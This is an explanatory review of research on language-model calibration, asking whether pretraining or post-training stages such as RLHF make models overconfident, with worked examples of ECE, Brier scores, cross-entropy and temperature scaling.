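# Whether pretraining or post-training makes language models overconfident

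## What overconfidence in a language model means and how it is measured

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT write answers by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Every answer has a degree of confidence, either stated by the model ("I am 90% sure") or implicit in the token probabilities. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, while an overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies. *Position* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that current models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make them more so.

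Developers train a language model in several stages, and the remedy for overconfidence depends on which stage causes it. If a model picks it up from the text it first learns from, developers would have to change that text. If it comes from the training objective, they can change the objective. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a loss that is smallest when the percentage a model writes equals its real chance of being right. Some of the overconfidence may also come from how people ask the model about its answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented a model's answer as if the user had proposed it, then asked how likely it was to be correct. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

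Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. An earlier exception was the GPT-4 report, which recorded how training on human feedback affected calibration. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who can compare training stages only where a developer has released versions of the model from before and after each stage.

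### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the training stages because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published the data and intermediate models for each one (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually follows. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no fixed role as an assistant. The Olmo 3 team followed the main run with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, and then with a shorter stage that taught the model to handle long texts. Even a base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. Pretraining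 uses far more compute than the later stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports about 1.05 million GPU-hours for pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, compared with some 97,000 for the preference training and reinforcement learning of its reasoning version.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. In SFT, the model trains on pairs of prompts and example responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines SFT as using the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the difference is in the training text.

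Preference training changes the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to score answers as those people would, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of these stages; *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it as a final step after SFT and preference training. It replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a program that compares the model's final number with the known result. Ettinger and colleagues also released versions of Olmo 3 trained with RLVR directly from the base model, which lets researchers study this stage without the two before it.

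### Token probability, sampled confidence and stated confidence

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What is the capital of France?" to explain what confidence in an answer could mean. Suppose a small model with limited factual knowledge replies "Paris".

If a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris", its token probability is the probability it gave to the tokens of that reply, say 0.4. For a longer reply, researchers multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens, and they often take the geometric mean so that long answers do not score low merely because of their length. But the model could also have written "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The answer's total probability is split among these wordings, so the probability of any one of them does not show how strongly the model favours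 Paris. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a single letter stands for the whole answer.

To measure sampled confidence, researchers ask the model the same question many times, drawing tokens at the model's own probabilities, and group the replies by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model for the grouping. If seven in ten replies mean Paris, two Rome and one Berlin, the sampled confidence in Paris is 70%.

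Stated confidence is the figure a model writes when the prompt asks how confident it is, as in "Paris, 95%". The model generates this number as text, and it need not match the 0.4 or the 70%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small assistant models, given the plainest prompts, state a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time.

Another measure, P(True), has features of both token probability and stated confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and record the probability of the letter that stands for "True". This is a token probability, but it measures the model's verdict on the answer rather than the answer's wording. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, P(True) was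 fairly well calibrated on the model's own answers when the prompt included some solved examples. Without examples, it was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%.

One model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 with P(True) and 0.46 with stated percentages. A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so its stated percentages may be inaccurate more because it responds poorly to the request than because it can't estimate its own accuracy. But the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model with full post-training, showed a similar difference, with gaps of 0.11 for P(True) and 0.41 for stated percentages.

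The two signals also agree poorly from one question to the next. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked the ChatGPT model of late 2023 to add "certain" or "uncertain" to its answers to questions from Google searches. It was certain and wrong on 42% of the questions. When a threshold on token probability was used to separate confident answers from unconfident ones, the model was confident and wrong on 13%. The rank correlation between the two signals was only 0.22. The comparison somewhat favors token probability, because Ni and colleagues tuned the threshold on similar questions but did not tune the verbal labels.

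The token probability of an answer depends on the prompt more than these comparisons suggest. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held answers fixed and varied only the text before them, using five open assistant models and four sets of questions. The answers' mean token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A likely reason is that a request for a short guess leaves less probability on full-sentence wordings, the reason Nakkiran and colleagues give for distrusting token probability. If the prompt also changes when a base model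 is compared with its assistant version, the difference in token probability may come from the prompt.

### Scoring calibration

The usual definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence. A test has too few questions to check every level separately, so one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares, within each bin, average confidence with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

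$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. For example, a model might give 40 answers at 95% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 60 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13. An underconfident model could have the same ECE, because the formula takes absolute values. This model is overconfident on average because its mean confidence, 74%, is higher than its accuracy, 61%.

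The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in an answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected Brier score for reporting $p$ is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The table shows scores for the 100 answers in the example under three ways of reporting confidence. The last column gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence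 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

| Confidence reported for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 70% and 55% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 61% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The overconfident model in the first row has a slightly worse Brier score than a model that always assigns 50% confidence, which would score 0.25.

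A reliability diagram plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The two groups in the example would lie at (0.95, 0.70) and (0.60, 0.55), both below the diagonal. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on questions for the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, which is close to the diagonal. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. A reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a large gap may come from only a few questions.

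### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its reported confidence never shows which answers are more doubtful. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models by the Brier score and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and correctly reports its chance of being right.

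Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures it and depends only on the order of the confidences. In the example, lowering 95% to 70% and 60% to 55% fixes calibration completely but leaves AUROC at 0.58, little better than the 0.50 expected from chance. A simple rescaling can therefore undo the damage from a training stage that only inflates confidences, but not from one that scrambles their order, which loses information about which answers to doubt. Kim and Kang recommend reporting AUROC beside ECE because ECE, unlike AUROC, shifts with accuracy.

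### Why one model can have many ECEs

Calibration depends on the set of questions. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence is calibrated on a quiz where it gets 90% right and badly overconfident on one where it gets 60%. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that, after correcting the confidence of several models, the average ECE was still 7.4% on a set of medical questions but below 5% on most other benchmarks. Measured calibration also depends on how answers are marked. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of a looser one, measured accuracy fell by about 11 points, with no change in the models.

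Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose that 50 answers have confidence 0.82 and 92% of them are right, while another 50 have confidence 0.88 and 78% are right. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so it shows no error. Splitting it into two bins, one for each group, gives an ECE of 0.10. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, and Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of answers. Bins with equal numbers are awkward to form when many answers have the same confidence. In *Rational Tuning*, GPT-4o Mini returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, enough to fill more than four bins out of ten. In practice, the choice of bins may matter less than the prompt. In Kim and Kang's comparison of stated confidence with token probability, switching between ways of estimating ECE moved the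 result by at most 0.027, while a change in the preceding text moved it by 0.287.

On multiple-choice questions, the researcher must also decide whether to score only the option the model chose or all of them. Suppose a model assigns 0.85 to its choice and 0.05 to each of three others, and is right 70% of the time. Scoring only the choice gives an ECE of 0.15. Scoring all four options gives 0.075, because the small probabilities are nearly correct and lower the average error. Kadavath and colleagues also note that counting only the top option yields a larger ECE. The effect reverses when the researcher asks for a separate percentage on each option, since those percentages need not add up to 100. A model that answers 95% for every option would have an ECE of 0.70, because only one option in four is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options in this way, so their 0.46 for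 Gemma's stated percentages can be compared with the same model's P(True) but not with an ECE computed on chosen answers alone.

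## Why predicting the next token tends to give calibrated probabilities

Researchers generally find that a base model's token probabilities are well calibrated, even though nobody trains the model to estimate its own accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks. The likely explanation is the loss that pretraining minimizes.

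### Cross-entropy as a proper scoring rule

The pretraining loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token that the model gave a probability of 90% adds 0.105 nats to the loss, and a token that it gave 1% adds 4.6.

Suppose a passage continues in a certain way with frequency $q$ and in some other way the rest of the time. If a model assigns probability $p$ to that continuation, its expected loss is

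$$L(p)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $(p-q)/\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)$, which is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at $p=q$, which makes cross-entropy a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

For example, a model might give its answers a probability of 70% on a group of similar questions where the text goes on to give the same answer 60% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.696 nats, compared with 0.673 nats if it gave them 60%.

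| Probability given to an answer that is right 60% of the time | Expected loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.696 |
| 90% | 0.984 |
| 99% | 1.848 |

Overconfidence raises the loss only slightly when it is mild but much more when the model is nearly certain, because the loss on a wrong answer grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to the right one approaches zero.

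Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities. Each example pushes an answer's logit by an amount proportional to the outcome (1 if the text gives that answer, 0 if not) minus the probability. Over ten of the questions above, at a probability of 70%, the six right answers push the logit up by 0.3 each and the four wrong ones push it down by 0.7 each. The upward pushes total 1.8 and the downward pushes total 2.8, so the probability falls. At 60%, the six upward pushes of 0.4 balance the four downward pushes of 0.6.

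The same reasoning applies to answers of several tokens. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a model that minimizes the next-token loss also minimizes the loss on complete answers.

### Why a proper loss is not enough

This argument assumes that training can change the probability for one group of questions without affecting the others, which may not be possible in a model with few parameters. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data with two possible labels. The label is always 0 on the left of the range, always 1 on the right, and equally likely to be either in the middle. The ideal prediction across the middle is a flat 50%, but an S-shaped curve has to rise there, so the best-fitting curve gives probabilities above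 and below 50% to cases that are even. Predicting 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

Błasiok and colleagues then show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected proper loss. If the cases given 70% come true 60% of the time, replacing every 70% with 60% lowers the loss. If every predicted probability already matches the observed frequency, no replacement lowers the loss. This condition is called local loss optimality because it compares a predictor only with relabelled versions of itself. A mediocre predictor can satisfy it, so a model can be calibrated without being close to the best possible one. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If smooth relabellings could lower the loss only slightly, the calibration error is small, and vice versa.

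Large neural networks plausibly come close to this condition. A few extra layers can compute a simple relabelling, so a network that was still miscalibrated could lower its loss by learning one, and further training would probably find it. This argument is heuristic, and it assumes that training lowers the loss on new examples. A network that passes over a small dataset many times can keep lowering its loss on those examples while its loss on new ones rises. Błasiok and colleagues say this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers, including those Guo and colleagues studied in 2017, was overconfident. Many language models train on most of their pretraining text only once, so nearly every training example is new. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers often watch only the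 error rate and keep training.

### Earlier models fine-tuned as classifiers

Smaller pretrained models can become less calibrated when fine-tuned on limited data. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa (2019) and T5 (2020) on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Early in fine-tuning, accuracy and confidence rose at different rates, and ECE fluctuated. Once accuracy levelled off, confidence kept rising, and ECE rose with it. Confidence rose on wrong answers as well as right ones, and Chen and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn to become calibrated.

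On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, T5 reached 86.5% accuracy with an average confidence of 94.9%. It averaged 84% confidence on the answers it got wrong. On HANS, a set of trickier sentence pairs unlike those in its training data, accuracy fell to 55% while confidence stayed at 92%.

Another result from the same experiments fits the theory of local loss optimality well. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by a single constant, which developers choose to minimize the loss on held-out data. It reduced T5's ECE on MNLI from 8.4 to 2.8 percentage points without changing any answers. Fine-tuning had therefore left miscalibration that adjusting one number could mostly remove. On HANS, temperature scaling helped much less, reducing ECE from 37 to 29 points.

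These results do not show that pretraining itself makes models overconfident. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that models of this kind were well calibrated on their pretraining task, filling in masked words, and became overconfident when fine-tuning overwrote what they had learned. Fine-tuning does not always make models overconfident. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that RoBERTa and the similar model BERT were calibrated on three tasks when the test questions resembled the training questions. When fine-tuning stops may explain part of the disagreement, since ECE in the experiments by Chen and colleagues rose steadily only after accuracy had stopped improving.

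Chen and colleagues also report that pretrained models had higher confidence in their wrong answers than models without pretraining. This isn't evidence that pretraining harms calibration, because confidence in wrong answers can rise while a model stays perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that gives 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a more accurate model that gives 90% to every answer and is right 90% of the time, but the second model has higher confidence in its wrong answers.

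### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. These models were naturally calibrated token by token but mostly produced gibberish. For open-ended questions, we therefore also need to explain why the probabilities a model gives to the meanings of whole answers should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation and prove part of it.

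They first group replies by meaning, as sampled confidence also requires. This lets them analyse the language model as a classifier that chooses among meanings, although nobody trained it as one.

Suppose that on some set of questions the model gives 70% to its favoured meaning and is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that meaning by 0.643, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, lowers the 70% to 60%. This adjustment keeps the relative probabilities of the wordings within each meaning unchanged and lowers the expected loss by 0.023 nats per question, the same reduction as from 0.696 to 0.673 in the two-outcome example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's confidence in its favoured meanings is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its cross-entropy. Their proof covers any model, any way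 of grouping replies and any set of questions, and they also prove an approximate version.

The theorem does not show whether real base models have already made these gains. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that they have when the adjustment is easy for the model to learn. They consider this plausible because it is a much weaker assumption than that pretraining finds the best possible model. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and co-authors partly supports the assumption, but it applies to the model with the lowest loss in a slightly larger family, which may not be the model that training finds. The assumption must also hold on the test questions, not just on average over the web, so pretraining has to include enough text like those questions.

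An adjustment to meanings is harder to learn than it looks, because a language model has to carry it out one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer to the question about the capital of France, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before the reply has taken shape. The right factor for each possible next token depends on $g$, the probability that a reply continuing with that token will end up with the favoured meaning. Before rescaling, the factor in this example is

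$$1-0.357\,g$$

If the first token is "Paris", $g$ is close to 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it is "Rome", $g$ is close to 0 and the factor is 1. If it is "The", as in "The capital of France is", the model hasn't named a city yet, so $g$ is 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" becomes 14% less likely, "Rome" becomes a third more likely, and the probability of "The" doesn't change. If the model starts with "The", it makes the remaining correction when it reaches the name of the city.

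Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small calculation can make the adjustment if $g$ is available at each token, but not that a model would learn this calculation in training. In practice, the important condition is that the model can predict what its own reply will mean, starting before the first token. It has to estimate how often its replies would mean Paris, Rome or Berlin, but it doesn't need the correct answer to do so.

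From this they derive a rule they call heuristic: a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of meanings among its own answers. Checking this condition doesn't require an answer key. The rule covers models trained with cross-entropy, including by supervised fine-tuning. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training or RLVR, but it doesn't rule it out.

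### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments. The models were mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions selected to be hard for earlier GPT models (SimpleQA). For each question, they put five solved examples in the prompt and drew 50 replies. They then compared the sampled confidence in the most common answer with how often that answer was correct.

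The solved examples set the style of the reply, which was either a word or phrase or a full sentence. On the mathematics questions, a third style added written reasoning before the answer. Base models were well calibrated in nearly all of the experiments where they answered without written reasoning. The smallest models did about as well as the largest, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. In earlier work on multiple-choice questions, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, calibration improved with size, but those studies measured the probability the model gave to an answer letter.

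The two direct styles gave similar results, which is evidence that calibration doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. If it did, calibration should have been worse in the sentence style, which allows many more wordings of the same answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how easily models can predict their own answers. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights on each to give the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. Doing this for GSM8K in all three styles gave 15 cases. Calibration error was low when the answers were easy to predict. Answers were hard to predict and poorly calibrated when the models wrote out their reasoning, and when the 0.5-billion model answered in sentences. That small model is an exception to the general finding on direct answers, but the theory would predict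 it. The test is limited because it covers one question set and most of the hard cases involve long replies, which could harm calibration for some other reason.

### When the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, worsened the calibration of base models on both sets of mathematics questions. The same models were calibrated on the same questions when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause. The theory's explanation is that a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict its final answer before writing them out, so it could not easily have learned to adjust the probability of that answer from the first token.

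The base models were underconfident in these experiments. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 replies was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. If 30 of the 50 replies reach the correct number and the other 20 go wrong in various ways, sampled confidence is 60%, yet across questions like this one the most common answer may be right nearly every time. Independent mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong number, so they lower the confidence in the correct answer without making any one wrong answer common.

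Assistant models that wrote out their reasoning were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder mathematics questions. Written reasoning can therefore make a model either underconfident or overconfident. The base-model results don't support the idea that it makes a model overconfident before post-training.

### How overconfident writers can produce calibrated probabilities

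A model that learns to imitate internet writing may pick up overconfident wording, because people who write on the internet often claim more certainty than they should. But its token probabilities reflect how often writers continue a text in each way, regardless of how certain each writer sounds.

Ten forum posts might answer the same trivia question, each beginning with "It's definitely". Seven might then give the right name and three the same wrong one. The writers are overconfident as a group, because all ten claim certainty and only seven are right. A model that fits these posts well gives nearly 100% to the word "definitely" and then 70% to the right name, and both probabilities match the text. But the model's replies still repeat the writers' overconfident "definitely", and a reader who sees only one reply can't see the 70%.

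A model also has reason to spread its probability when writers agree on an answer that it doesn't know. An answer key to a quiz gives one answer per question, but a small model that hasn't memorized the key must still predict it. Cross-entropy penalizes the model heavily if it puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, so its probabilities come to reflect the limits of its knowledge. The five solved examples in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments probably help, because they make the prompt look like text in which correct answers follow questions.

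A percentage written in the text is a token the model learns to predict, like any other. If people who write "95% sure" are right 75% of the time, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model writes "95%" as often as they do. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule for the probability that the model assigns to the token "95", but it does not compare the number 95 with the accuracy of the answer. A base model's token probabilities can therefore be well calibrated even when the confidence it states in text is not.

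### Common falsehoods and invented facts

A model can also match its training text without matching the truth. If 80% of the passages on some subject repeat a popular myth, a model that fits them perfectly gives the myth a probability of 80%, which is calibrated as a prediction of what people write but badly overconfident as a judgement about the world. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the correct answers differ from those found in typical text. Pretraining can therefore cause overconfidence on subjects where people often make the same mistake.

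Kalai and Vempala argue that a calibrated model will make things up even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from any rule or pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Many such facts appear only once in a large body of text. By a standard result in statistics, the share of facts seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the share of new text that will state facts not in the sample. A model that predicts text well should therefore give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false, so almost all the ones it produces are false.

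For a training set of $n$ documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\geq\;\text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Hallucination here means generating a plausible falsehood. The last two terms are tiny when plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training set is large. With a billion documents, $7/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.0002. The proof assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The proof sets no such minimum for facts that appear many times in the text, such as the titles of published papers, or for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Models do invent paper titles, so those errors must have another cause.

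In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that respond to prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. More generally, they treat the model as a classifier that marks a statement valid when the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. A model that cannot reliably separate valid from invalid statements this way must generate invalid ones, unless it is miscalibrated at that threshold. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), this miscalibration is small when the loss is minimized.

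A model can make up a fact in this way without its probabilities being overconfident. For a birthday it has never seen, a calibrated model might spread its probability over all 365 days, giving each about 0.3%. A single sampled reply would then state one date, almost certainly wrong, with no sign of the model's uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked the assistant DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 has had post-training, so this does not test the theory about base models, but it does show that a model can answer without hedging even when repeated sampling indicates low confidence.

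Kalai and Vempala allow that a language model could avoid hallucinating, despite the title of their paper. A model that exactly matched the true distribution of error-free text would be calibrated and never wrong, but it would need an impractical amount of training data. A model that always replied "I don't know" would also make no errors, but it would be useless for predicting text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that post-training can reduce hallucination while making the model somewhat less calibrated. Calibration here means that the model makes statements about as often as they appear in ordinary text. A model that learned to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar birthdays would therefore become less calibrated without becoming more overconfident.

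## The same models before and after post-training

A post-trained model starts from its base model's weights, so researchers can measure what post-training changed by giving both versions the same questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from such comparisons that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. Most of the evidence supports this conclusion. The size of the harm is less certain, because researchers often gave the two versions different prompts and because the same behavior looks far worse under some ways of scoring confidence than under others.

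### An RLHF model repaired by temperature

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked mainly with base models. The largest ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model only had to answer with a letter. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A base model's good calibration therefore depends partly on the question format, and comparing it with its post-trained version can mislead if the format suits one better than the other.

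In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested an assistant that they had trained from the same base models with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor. This did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. But they found that they could repair most of the damage by dividing all the logits by one constant, the temperature, as Chen and colleagues did for T5. At temperature $T$, an option that had probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

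$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of three others. At a temperature of 2.5, the first option falls to 68% and the others rise to 11% each.

The same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the RLHF model's calibration on three separate sets of questions. Since a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, the original error must have been mostly overconfidence. The adjustment adds no knowledge about the questions, so the RLHF model must have kept much of the base model's information about which answers were doubtful. An earlier study of gender bias similarly found that its RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

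This is one brief test of one kind of RLHF, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that calibration shifts by varying degrees after RLHF, and they predict a separate temperature for each token. Their method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, which suggests that a single temperature does not fully correct the changes RLHF makes.

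Raising the temperature also does little to reduce the confidence that models express in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still favored expressions of certainty over expressions of doubt at the maximum temperature. Temperature divides all logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change which of two tokens is more probable, so raising it can weaken a preference for certain-sounding words but cannot reverse it.

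### The GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, a pair of reliability diagrams for the base model and the post-trained model on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI took the probability each model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of correct letters in each bin. The company describes the base model as highly calibrated and says that post-training hurt calibration significantly.

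An overconfident model gives too much probability to the letter it chooses, which leaves too little for the others, so its points on such a plot would fall below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left.

Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the change. The base and RLHF models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI used to test GPT-4, and RLHF greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If accuracy on the MMLU subset also stayed the same, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers must have changed.

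The plots don't show which part of post-training changed GPT-4's calibration. Its post-training included a reward model trained on human preferences, automatic graders that applied written rules and some additional fine-tuning data, but OpenAI withheld further details. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives more reason to suspect the reward-based steps than the imitation of examples, but the plots can't test that. The caption also doesn't specify whether both versions received the same prompt. The test covers only the probabilities of single letters, so it doesn't show how GPT-4's stated confidence changed.

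### Separating the weights from the chat template

People normally use a post-trained model through a chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. A base model usually gets plain text. Comparing the two in their usual settings therefore changes both the weights and the format.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these changes in six pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each base model MMLU questions as plain text and measured the probabilities of the four letters. They then tested the post-trained version, first on the same text and then with its chat template. The table shows the ECEs and the share of the total rise that came with the template.

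| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template | Share of rise from template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 17% |

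On average, the new weights account for about five-sixths of the rise and the template for about one-sixth. The models became worse calibrated while their accuracy rose, by 3.7 percentage points at the first step and 1.1 at the second.

The change in calibration differed widely between families. For the two Llama models, the template mattered about as much as the weights, but their calibration worsened least overall. Gemma 3 4B accounts for well over a third of the total rise across the six pairs. The average is therefore a fair summary of this set of models but a poor prediction for any one of them.

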